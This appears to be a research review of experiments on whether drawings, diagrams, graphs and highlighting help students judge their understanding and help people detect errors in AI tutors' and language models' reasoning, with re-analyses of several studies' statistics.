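The best results come from filling in diagrams, which is easier than drawing them. van de Pol (2020), in *Mapping and Drawing to Improve Students’ and Teachers’ Monitoring and Regulation*, reviews a 2014 experiment by van Loon and colleagues in which ninth graders read six texts about causes and effects. After reading all six, some students filled in diagrams made of empty boxes and arrows. Their average gamma was 0.56, compared with 0.07 for students without diagrams, which means they put about 78% of the pairs of texts in the right order instead of about 54%. The diagrams made students better judges of their understanding but didn't raise their test scores.

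When van de Pol's team repeated this in 2019, students who filled in a diagram had an average gamma of 0.43. Students who also had to draw the boxes and arrows averaged 0.28, though the difference between these two groups could have been due to chance. Students without diagrams averaged close to 0.

Free drawing has had less consistent effects. In *Do drawing tasks improve monitoring and control during learning from text?* (Schleinschok, Eitel and Scheiter, 2017), university students read five paragraphs about the northern lights, and after each paragraph, half of them drew what it described. The two groups had nearly identical gammas, 0.29 and 0.27. In a different analysis, the drawers' predictions followed their scores more closely, but only in the first of two experiments.

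Kostons and de Koning (2017) studied 116 fourth and fifth graders in *Does visualization affect monitoring accuracy, restudy choice, and comprehension scores*. Predictions were off by 25% on average among children who drew throughout the lesson and the test, 34% among those who drew only on first reading, and 31% among those who didn't draw. Kostons and de Koning describe the first group as more accurate than both of the others, but van de Pol's review counts only the difference between the first and second groups as statistically significant. Scores were higher among children who drew more of the things in the text and lower among those who drew more detail.

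In both experiments, the students who drew had a task that the control group didn't. Kollmer, Schleinschok and colleagues (2020), in *Is drawing after learning effective for metacognitive monitoring*, dealt with this by giving every student three minutes after each paragraph about the northern lights. One group went over the contents in their heads, another drew on blank paper, and a third added to a partly finished picture.

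| Task after each paragraph | Average confidence | Average test score | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Going over it mentally | 56% | 49% | 0.42 |
| Drawing on blank paper | 48% | 46% | 0.54 |
| Completing a picture | 47% | 46% | 0.35 |

Kollmer and colleagues conclude that drawing reduced overconfidence (d = 0.36), though it didn't significantly improve gamma. But their statistical model treated each student's five ratings as if they came from five different people, which makes the evidence for reduced overconfidence look stronger than it is. When each student's ratings are averaged, the students who drew were about 6 points less overconfident, with a standard error of about 4, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

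The partly finished pictures did make the drawings more informative. Among students who had them, better drawings went with better test scores (a correlation of 0.70). Among students who drew on blank paper, the correlation was only 0.18, so they could have learned little about their understanding from the quality of their drawings.

Wiley and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 188 students, and found the opposite pattern to Kollmer and colleagues. Sketching improved students' sense of which topics they had understood best, but students who sketched were just as overconfident as those who didn't. The students who sketched also scored slightly higher on the test, about 40% compared with 36%.

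The same experiment is also relevant to tutors that draw only some of the time. Among students who didn't sketch, those who had illustrations for half the topics were worse at telling which topics they had understood than those who had none (d = 0.62). Among students who sketched, the number of illustrations made no significant difference.

Wiley and colleagues think sketching led students to judge themselves by their comprehension instead of by things like their interest in the topic. Afterwards, 67% of the sketchers said they had judged themselves by signs of comprehension, compared with 43% of those who didn't sketch. But the researchers also counted any mention of a student's own drawings as a sign of comprehension, which must account for some of the gap.

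### Better judgement hasn't led to better choices

Knowing which topics are weak is useful if a student then studies them again. In the experiments by Schleinschok and colleagues, students mostly chose to reread the paragraphs they thought they had understood least. Their choices only moderately matched the paragraphs they had actually understood least, and drawing didn't improve the match. In the second experiment, students could reread their chosen paragraphs before the test, but those who drew still scored no higher, perhaps because few students did much rereading.

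The children in Kostons and de Koning's experiment also chose what to restudy partly according to their own predictions, but their choices were almost unrelated to what they had understood. Rereading didn't produce a difference between the groups. In van de Pol's 2019 experiment, diagrams clearly improved students' predictions but not their choices of what to restudy.

### Students notice empty boxes more than wrong ones

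The diagram experiments also recorded where students left boxes empty or put in information that wasn't in the text. The table shows how closely people's expectations of a student's test score followed each of these flaws in that student's diagram. A negative gamma means that more flaws went with lower expectations.

| Who made the prediction | Missing information | Wrong entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
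| Students who filled in a diagram right after each text (2014) | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Students who filled in diagrams after all the texts (2014) | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Students who filled in diagrams after all the texts (2019) | −0.71 | 0.10 |
| Students who drew their own diagrams (2019) | −0.45 | 0.12 |
| Teachers who looked at filled-in diagrams (2019) | −0.67 | −0.04 |
| Teachers who looked at students' own diagrams (2019) | −0.56 | 0.35 |

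Students expected to do worse when they had left something out of their diagrams, but their expectations weren't reliably related to how much they had got wrong, even though wrong entries went with somewhat lower test scores. Students can easily notice an empty box, but to notice a wrong entry they need to know the right one, which they would probably have written if they had known it.

More surprisingly, the teachers expected *higher* scores from students whose own diagrams had more wrong entries. One possible reason is that a wrong entry still fills a space, so a diagram full of mistakes can look more complete than one with gaps. In a later think-aloud study by van de Pol's team, teachers often misjudged how many of the connections in a diagram were correct.

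Looking at diagrams made teachers better at choosing which texts a student should study again, but it didn't significantly improve their estimates of the student's understanding.

These results are among the most relevant to oversight because the teachers were checking someone else's work. They suggest that drawing reveals omissions better than errors, whereas a tutor's wrong solution usually has nothing missing.

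### Watching the tutor draw

Watching someone draw a diagram falls between drawing it yourself and looking at a finished one. For *Effects of observing the instructor draw diagrams on learning from multimedia messages*, Fiorella ran five experiments with a short video lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in a siren's pitch as it passes. All the students heard the same explanation, but some saw finished diagrams while others watched the instructor draw them.

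In some versions, watching the drawing helped students apply the lesson, particularly students who knew little about the subject. It helped when they could see the instructor's hand but not when the lines appeared without one. That matters for AI tutors, which usually draw without a visible hand. *Drawing or gesturing?*, a 2026 paper on teaching statistics, describes a similar benefit in videos about the normal distribution. Students who saw the graphs drawn step by step understood the ideas better than students who saw static diagrams.

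These lessons were correct, so they don't show whether watching helps people catch a mistake, though it might. The false proof that every triangle is isosceles goes wrong when someone puts the point F inside the triangle. A student who sees this happen has a moment to ask why F goes there, while in the finished figure F is one point among several. But the tutor may move on before the student thinks to ask.

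### Noticing a gap and noticing a mistake

No known study has had people draw a problem themselves and then counted how many of an AI's mistakes they caught. The experiments on self-judgement measured whether students knew how well they had understood a correct text. A student can know that they don't understand right triangles and still not realise that 5.8 metres is wrong.

Students who judge their own understanding better may notice gaps in it, but it's unclear whether they would then check the tutor's solution more carefully or accept it because they think the tutor knows better. In the experiment by Kollmer and colleagues, the students who drew were less confident but no more knowledgeable. If the same happened with a tutor, students would have more reason to check its solution but would be no better able to do so.

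Drawing could help more directly if students compared their own sketch with the tutor's answer. *When Can Making a Drawing Hinder Problem Solving?* calls using a drawing to catch one's own mistakes "visual monitoring". It describes earlier research in which mathematicians and middle-school students drew to keep track of their progress. The paper examines how drawing affects *linear overgeneralisation*, the belief that when one quantity doubles, a related quantity must double too.

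Suppose a tutor says that doubling the sides of a square garden doubles its area. A student who draws both gardens on squared paper can see that the small one fits into the large one four times. But a student who shares the tutor's belief might draw "twice as big" as two small gardens side by side. That drawing has twice the area because only one pair of sides has doubled, and the student would take it as confirmation of the tutor's claim.

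The value of a student's drawing therefore depends on how often the student and the tutor make the same mistake. In the same invented set of 100 solutions, 30 of them wrong, a student might draw each problem and reject any solution that doesn't match the drawing. Because students also make mistakes, we assume that the student's drawings conflict with 20% of the correct solutions too.

| Wrong solutions that match the student's drawing | Wrong ones flagged (of 30) | Correct ones flagged (of 70) | d′ |
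| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27 | 14 | 2.12 |
| 40% | 18 | 14 | 1.10 |

The student in the second row does exactly as well as the earlier student who had no drawing. Nobody has measured how often students and AI tutors draw the same wrong picture. They may do so fairly often when a misconception is common, since language models learn from text people wrote.

Students may also make poor use of the comparison. In *My Drawing is Quite Different!* (Fiorella, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), 116 undergraduates drew the circulatory system while studying a text about it. Those who then compared their drawings with a supplied picture mostly noticed superficial differences and became less accurate at judging their own performance. The experiment was part of a US project, described in ECR Hub's *Exploring the Comprehension and Meta-comprehension Benefits of Learner-Generated Drawings in Science*,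 that set out to study how students compare their drawings with an instructor's and revise the errors.

The supplied picture was there to help students correct their drawings. A student who used an AI tutor's incorrect figure the same way would change their own sketch even if it was right.

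## Do people find more mistakes when an AI's reasoning is drawn?

The drawing experiments measured how well students judged their own understanding, usually of a correct text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead had people judge an AI's math solutions, most of which were wrong. This experiment is the closest to a test of whether a drawing helps people check an AI tutor. It compared four ways of showing a solution, including a graph of the steps.

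### Four versions of the same solution

One of the problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with tiles 6 inches across. The floor is 60 inches (5 feet) wide and 120 inches (10 feet) long, so its area is 50 square feet. As an invented example, suppose a solution converts the 60 inches to 6 feet and gets 60 square feet. Here is how each format would present it.

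| Format | What the checker sees |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text | Paragraphs that explain the steps in order, with the calculations |
| Interactive text | One highlighted step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back |
| Interactive code | A line of simplified program code for each step, with a running list of values |
| Interactive graph | Boxes for 60 inches, 6 feet and the other values, with arrows showing which values lead to which |

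The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Each wrong solution had four to seven steps and contained one of nine kinds of mistake, such as an arithmetic error, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates and gave each ten solutions in a single format. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers excluded four students who answered unusually fast or slowly, leaving about 31 for each format.

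| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both kinds of accuracy. If you picked one student at random from the graph group and one from the plain-text group, the student with the graph would have judged more solutions correctly about three times out of four, counting ties as half. The formats did not differ significantly in time.

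### Did the graph make people more accurate or more suspicious?

Nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups. The graph could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious.

Zhou and colleagues call the 85.6% an error detection rate, but it also includes judgements of the one correct solution. If H is the error detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

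accuracy = [9H + (1 − F)]/10

H must have been between 84.0% (if nobody rejected the correct solution) and 95.1% (if everybody did) for the graph group, and between 70.6% and 81.7% for the plain-text group. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph group caught a larger share of the wrong solutions whatever the false alarm rates were.

That doesn't settle whether they were better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones. If the plain-text readers rejected 20% of the correct solutions and the graph readers rejected 40%, both groups would have a d′ of about 1.45, and the graph would have changed only their bias. With about 31 correct solutions judged in each format, there would be 6 false alarms with plain text and 12 with the graph, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

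False alarms matter more when a tutor is usually right. If 30 of a tutor's 1,000 solutions were wrong, the plain-text readers in this example would catch 22 of them and reject 194 correct solutions. The graph readers would catch 27 and reject 388 correct ones.

The graph group's 85.2% success rate at finding the faulty step is partly reassuring, because it shows that these students were really finding mistakes. Someone who rejected every solution without reading it would have to guess the step, and would be right between 14% and 25% of the time.

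But suspicion could have helped the students find mistakes. A student who slightly doubts a unit conversion may be more likely to report it if most of the solutions seem wrong. After finding mistakes in the first five solutions, a student has good reason to expect one in the sixth. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between wrong and correct solutions. They wanted every student to see all nine kinds of mistake, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the session too tiring.

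### How much of the gain came from the graph?

The three interactive formats also all put the question beside the solution, listed the main quantities from the question, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. The interactive text had these features but no graph, and it beat plain text by 7.1 percentage points on correct judgements, compared with 12.1 for the graph. On finding the faulty step, it beat plain text by 13.2 points, compared with 19.1 for the graph.

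That leaves a gap of 5 or 6 points between the graph and the interactive text. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in correct judgements among the three interactive formats, so the graph may have added little or nothing beyond the other features. They didn't test a graph without the colours and the list.

The list of quantities may also have been more useful in the experiment than it would be with a real tutor. In the bathroom problem, the list would give the tile size as 6 inches. If a step used 16 inches, a student could find the mistake by comparing the two. This works because the researchers planted the mistake in one step and left the rest of the page unchanged. A tutor that had misread the question would probably write 16 inches in the list as well.

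The paper's statistics also contain mistakes. It reports the same overall test result, 13.12, for correct judgements, faulty steps found and time. Three different measures would almost never give the same result to two decimal places, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. It also gives 300.8 for one comparison between two groups, but that statistic counts pairs of people, with ties as halves, so it has to end in .0 or .5. The averages may still be right, but somebody should recalculate the tests from the students' answers, especially since two of the comparisons between interactive and plain text were only just significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.045).

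All of the students had taken at least one math course beyond high school, and the problems were for children. Zhou and colleagues chose this combination because they wanted to study checking rather than problem-solving. They compare the students to programmers reviewing a colleague's code. In a classroom, the students' role would be closer to the teacher's than to the pupils'.

### When plain steps did better

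The experiment by Lim and colleagues, described earlier, compared six formats, all of them written. Plain step-by-step text did best at helping people find the faulty step, and a plan followed by its execution did much worse. The percentages are based on small counts.

| Format | Wrong solutions flagged | Faulty step found, when people named one | Correct solutions flagged | Votes for most helpful |
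| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Majority vote among several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

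People flagged between 92% and 96% of the wrong solutions in every format, but the formats differed in how often people could say where the mistake was. They could do so 21 of 22 times in one format and 12 of 21 times in another, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The same two formats had false alarms in 2 of 26 and 5 of 26 judgements, a difference of three that could easily be chance.

The high detection rates may be due to the experiment's design. Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, with a mistake in only some of them, so they could notice when two versions conflicted. A student with one answer from one tutor can't make this comparison.

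It isn't clear why people had so much trouble with the plan. A plan and its execution go through the same solution twice, which may give people two places to look for one mistake. Lim and colleagues point out that the formats also differed in length and wording, so the structure may not be the only cause. Extra structure didn't always make mistakes much harder to find. People who read a series of smaller questions found the faulty step nearly as often as those who read plain steps.

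People preferred the plan only slightly to plain steps overall, but the gap was larger when Lim and colleagues asked which format made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. The plan got 16 votes, the smaller questions got 15, and the plain steps got 4. Yet the plan was one of the worst formats for finding the faulty step.

Preference and performance matched more closely in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Students were most satisfied with the graph, and those who used it also did best. But they most wanted to use the interactive text for studying math in the future.

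Plain text was the worst format in one experiment and the best in the other. However, Lim and colleagues displayed every format as a list of separate steps, so their plain text already had some of the order that Zhou and colleagues added to theirs. Their solutions were also a little shorter and contained only two kinds of mistake, wrong calculations and false premises. Since none of their formats included a graph or a picture, their results don't contradict the finding that a graph can help.

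### Does a video expose mistakes better than text?

Ku, Chong and colleagues (2025) claim in *TheoremExplainAgent* that animated explanations of theorems expose flaws in a model's reasoning that text doesn't reveal. Their system turns a theorem into a narrated animation. One AI model plans the scenes and writes the narration, and another writes programs to draw the scenes, with up to five attempts if a program crashes. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the system finished a video for 93.8% of 240 theorems in math, physics, chemistry and computer science.

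They support this with an example about *chain codes*, which record the outline of a shape in a digital image as a list of directions. In a simple version, 0 means right, 1 up, 2 left and 3 down. If you go clockwise around a square from its top left corner, you move right, down, left and up, so the code is 0, 3, 2, 1.

Ku and colleagues report that they could tell from the model's text explanation of a chain code that its answer was wrong, but not why. They worked out why from the video, in which the model gave the wrong codes for some movements and put arrows in the wrong places. But they knew how chain codes work, which a student watching the video might not.

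Whether a viewer would notice such a mistake depends on how the program draws the arrows. In another invented example, a model confuses up with down and gives the code for the square as 0, 1, 2, 3. If the program uses the usual meanings of the numbers, the arrows go right, up, left and down, tracing a second square above the real one, and almost anyone would see that something was wrong. If the program uses the model's swapped meanings, the arrows follow the real square and only the labels are wrong, so only someone who knows that 1 means up would notice.

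An arrow can also be misplaced because of a drawing error unrelated to the reasoning. Most of the videos had small layout faults, such as overlapping text or shapes of inconsistent size. Viewers who get used to ignoring these may also ignore a misplaced arrow that reflects a mistake in the reasoning.

Ku and colleagues asked 12 science and engineering students to rate a sample of 40 videos for qualities such as accuracy, logical flow and layout. The ratings did not test whether the students noticed mistakes. An AI grader's scores agreed fairly well with the students' ratings of how relevant the visuals were (a correlation of 0.72) but hardly at all with their ratings of accuracy and depth (0.14). Ku and colleagues suspect that people easily notice layout problems but struggle to judge long narration in detail. If so, a long video could be harder to check than a page of text. They also warn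 that undetected mistakes could give people false confidence in wrong reasoning.

### Finding a mistake among a hundred steps

Most of the solutions that Zhou, Lim and their colleagues used had fewer than eight steps, but reasoning models often write more than a hundred before they answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a program that works in four stages to help people find mistakes in these long reasoning traces.

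1. An AI model splits the trace into sentences, labels what each one does (planning or calculating, for example) and picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. The model links each of these claims to the earlier ones it relies on.
3. One tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and a logic program tests whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it.
4. ReasonDiag draws the results. One diagram places the steps along a line, marks suspect ones in red, and draws red arcs to later steps that depend on them. Another groups the steps into sections and connects each one to its premises.

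A math student used ReasonDiag to check a 97-step calculation. The final answer had a red outline, which meant it depended on an earlier mistake. The student followed the red lines back and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Someone with only the text might have had to reread much of the calculation to find the error.

Another user checked an answer about a baseball player's 1977 season. The lines showed that the answer depended on very few steps. The first of these gave a statistic as uncertain, but later steps presented it as fact without new evidence.

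But the red marks are often wrong. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 traces in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. ReasonDiag flagged about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only about 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, asked directly to judge each sentence, flagged about 66% of the faulty ones, and about 43% of its flags were right. At ReasonDiag's rates, a trace with 10 faulty sentences would have about 26 red marks, 18 of them false. Chen and colleagues accept this because a person can dismiss a false mark but may never look at a faulty step that has no mark. They also found that many false marks come from a single wrong one, which spreads to the steps that depend on it.

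Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them find the wrong steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading the text alone. But nobody in the study did the same task with only the text, and the researchers don't report how many mistakes people found. Even if ReasonDiag does help, most of the benefit might come from the red marks rather than the diagram.

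One user complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that finding the cause of a mistake still took a fair amount of reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that people could quickly diagnose a false fact when the program showed them the evidence, but subtle errors in logic took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

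### Checking an AI's data analysis

Designers have also drawn the steps an AI takes to analyse data. The AI usually does this by writing code, which many people who need the results can't read easily. *WaitGPT* (2024) describes an early system that turns the code into a diagram while the model is still writing it. Each operation, such as filtering a table, has its own place in the diagram, where the user can inspect or change it. Small pictures of tables show how the size of the data changes.

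Suppose a teacher asks for the average score of 200 students, and the AI's code leaves out anyone who missed one of the tests. The diagram might show the table shrinking from 200 rows to 120. The teacher could notice this without reading any code and ask why 80 students are missing. Unlike the details in a picture the model draws to illustrate its own account, the row counts come from running the code on the data, so they can reveal unintended effects of the code.

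*WaitGPT* reports that its system helped the 12 people who tested it detect errors and also made them more confident in the results. A study this small is weak evidence of either effect.

*ViseGPT* (2025) instead turns the user's request into a set of tests, runs the AI's code against them and shows the results on a chart. For instance, if a user asks for dates in a particular format, the tool can test whether the finished table has them. Because the tests are based on the request rather than the code, they are more independent than a diagram of the code, but they would miss an error if the tool and the model misinterpreted the request in the same way.

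More recent systems deal with long analyses that follow several ideas at once. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) draws such an analysis like the plot of a story. Each column of the data is a "character", shown as a line that runs through the steps in which the AI uses it. A user can trace a finding back to the data behind it, tell the AI to ignore it, or stop a line of inquiry. Users gave the system an average usability score of 87.08 out of 100 and rated it well for following and directing the AI. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many wrong findings people caught.

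### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people corrected an AI's mistakes. In two of its experiments, people solved visual puzzles in which shapes in a three-by-three grid follow hidden rules. They had to choose the missing last panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation of it or a heat map of the puzzle. People could change their answer after each stage.

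| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, and its explanation made them more confident but didn't help them resist wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted their first answer, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

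To make the heat maps, Cohen and colleagues covered one small part of the puzzle at a time and measured how much the AI's score for its chosen answer changed. A bright patch shows that the answer depended on that part of the puzzle, but it doesn't show which rule the AI applied to the shapes, so the checker has no rule to test.

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 people. The researchers chose puzzles for which the AI was right six times out of ten. People without the AI solved 24.6% of them. People who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heat map, a written explanation or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. Anyone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 60%.

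The third experiment used written logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was again right six times out of ten, and each of the four groups had 20 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers overall | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
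| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's written explanations helped people both to follow it when it was right and to correct it when it was wrong. If the explanations had only increased trust, people would have corrected it less often. But on the visual puzzles, people given written explanations had the lowest correction rate, 16.2%, compared with 37.5% for people shown probabilities, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

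Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a problem that is already in words, whereas a person solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't confirm it. ChatGPT-5 answered the logic questions and two other models answered the puzzles, so the explanations may have differed in quality. Nobody received a diagram with the logic questions, so we don't know whether a good diagram would have worked better than the written explanations. The paper also gives identical test results for overall accuracy and for corrections in the logic experiment, which looks like the same kind of copying error as in the paper by Zhou and colleagues.

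### How large is the effect, and for which tasks?

Of these studies, only the one by Zhou and colleagues compared a drawing of an AI's steps with written steps and measured how many mistakes people found. The share of correct judgements was an estimated 12 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text, but only about 5 points higher than with better-laid-out text, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

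Changing the layout of text can have a larger effect than adding a graph. How often people found the faulty step differed by as much as 43 points between the written formats that Lim and colleagues tested, and by 19 points between the graph and the plain text in the other experiment. The two experiments used different people, problems and mistakes, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who wants students to catch more mistakes should probably separate the steps and keep the question in view before adding a graph.

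Conditions also favoured the graph, because the students could have solved the problems themselves and each mistake was in one step of a short solution. By contrast, most people couldn't solve the visual puzzles without help, and the heat maps gave them nothing to check against the rules. A diagram could save people more searching in a trace with a hundred steps than in a short solution, but the study of ReasonDiag didn't measure this.

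A graph of the steps also differs greatly from a picture of the problem. For the 5-metre ladder, the graph would have arrows from 5 and 3 to their squares, from the squares to 34, and from 34 to 5.8 metres. A student could easily see that the tutor had added the squares, but would still have to know that this was wrong. A scale drawing would make the mistake visible, but none of these experiments gave people one for checking a solution.

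## When do visual aids lead people to accept a wrong AI answer?

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students caught more mistakes with formats that gave each quantity its own colour. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, found the opposite with *highlighted chain of thought*, which colours the facts an AI takes from the question. The AI repeats the question and marks the facts it needs, then writes out its reasoning with matching marks wherever it uses those facts. A program turns the marks into colours. In the ladder problem, "5 metres" in the question and the 5 in 5² + 3² might both be yellow.

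Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. They gave 63 students ten answers each, either with the colours or with the same words and no colours. The students had up to two minutes to judge each answer and couldn't use scratch paper.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.48% | 78.82% |
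| Wrong answers rejected | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |

The highlights made students about 15 seconds faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Calculated from the averages, response bias (c) was about 0.45 with highlights and 0.11 without. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.14 with highlights and 1.39 without, so the students may have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

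The harm is better established than the benefit. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across students, the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers has a standard error of about 7 and is unlikely to be due to chance, while the 5.7-point gain on correct answers has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be due to chance.

The time limit complicates the comparison, because the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. Students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often. If they timed out on 7% of the answers they checked, and students with highlights never did, that would explain the whole gain on correct answers but only about 2 points of the loss on wrong ones. To explain the whole loss, students without highlights would have had to time out on almost 40% of the wrong answers.

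### How many wrong answers cancel out the benefit?

Whether highlights raise or lower total accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let w be the share of wrong answers. The gain and the loss cancel out when

(1 − w) × 5.66 = w × 17.38

w = 5.66 / (5.66 + 17.38) ≈ 0.246

If the measured averages are accurate, highlights raise total accuracy when fewer than about 24.6% of the answers are wrong, and lower it when more are. If highlights don't actually improve accuracy on correct answers, they lower total accuracy whenever some answers are wrong.

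Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of test questions, because the models were usually right. They estimate that highlights would lower accuracy for all five models on a set of spatial reasoning questions, where the models got only 47% to 72% right.

But total accuracy can rise even when students catch fewer errors. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, students would judge about 815 answers correctly with highlights and 782 without, but they would also accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. They would reject 51 fewer correct answers and accept 17 more wrong ones, so the highlights would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

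The technique also makes the AI more accurate, which could make up for some of the missed errors. On four sets of arithmetic problems, it lowered the models' average error rate from about 12.5% to 9.8%. However, students accepted about 45% of wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. If we combine these figures, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would rise from about 3.5% to 4.4%. To keep that share from rising, the technique would have to eliminate nearly 40% of the AI's errors, but it eliminated about 21% on these problems.

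### Mistakes that the colours didn't mark

Nguyen and colleagues examined some of the wrong answers that students had accepted when shown highlights. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of a football game. The AI highlighted a 46-yard goal and a 19-yard goal and answered two. It had missed a 37-yard goal at the end of the passage, so the correct answer was three. The highlights drew attention to the two goals the AI had counted and away from the one it had missed.

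In another case, the AI highlighted the right facts but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours could help a student confirm that the numbers came from the question, but not that the multiplication was right.

This may partly explain why colours helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. The mistakes that Zhou and colleagues planted could clash with the rest of the page, and naming the faulty step takes more careful reading than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

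Highlights don't always increase overreliance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors' messages praised students effectively. An AI gave a verdict on each message and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted the parts it identified as good praise, explained its verdict in text, or did both.

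| What people saw | Wrong judgements when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 53% |
| Verdict only | 71% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% |
| Verdict and text explanation | 77% |
| Verdict, highlights and text explanation | 78% |

The text explanations significantly increased overreliance, but the highlights did not. In three-quarters of its errors, the AI failed to recognise good praise, so it probably had little to highlight. By contrast, the arithmetic answers had many coloured facts even when they were wrong. The trained tutors followed wrong advice less often than the others, but they rejected more correct advice and were less accurate overall.

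### Experts who explained away wrong answers

Highlights show where facts came from, but a visual aid can also show what the AI did with them. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built LinkQ, a program that answers questions using a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, the database runs the query, and the model summarises the results.

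Li and colleagues worked with specialists to design five visual aids that would help users notice errors.

| Visual aid | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| State diagram | The stage that LinkQ has reached, such as searching or writing the query |
| Query editor | The query itself, with comments explaining it |
| Table of names | The people, films and other things in the query, with short descriptions |
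| Query graph | The path that the query follows through the database |
| Results graph | The results, arranged along that path |

Fourteen practitioners tried LinkQ, and eight of them rated themselves as experts on knowledge graphs. The researchers told them LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, showed them an example of an unexpected answer, and put warning icons beside text written by the model. The researchers also chose some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

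Some participants still found reasons to believe wrong answers. When LinkQ answered that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant remembered the film was old but suggested the recent sequel might explain the answer. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security flaws for Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

Experts looked carefully at the query graph and tended to trust the answer if the graph matched the query they would have written. One was certain the answer would be right before running the query. But a sensible query can still return a wrong or incomplete answer. People with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at the query before running it.

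The state diagram was the participants' favourite, and Li and colleagues suspect that it contributed most to the overtrust. It shows the same stages whether the model finds the right film or the wrong one, so users can learn from it how LinkQ works in general but not whether a particular answer is correct.

This was a qualitative study with no control group, so it can't show that the visual aids caused the overtrust. The same people might have accepted as many wrong answers, or more, from a plain chat window. Three participants had also helped with LinkQ's early design. The study does show that people can have aids meant to expose errors, know that errors are likely, and still convince themselves that a wrong answer is right.

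Seven participants checked answers by following links to the original database entries, and five by looking up related facts, such as the full cast of a film. Four accepted answers without further checking, more often when the subject was unfamiliar.

### Charts that looked clear

LinkQ's users had at least some experience with the kind of database they were searching. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people with no training in charts or data analysis. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks with data on films or cars, such as showing an investor which kinds of film perform best.

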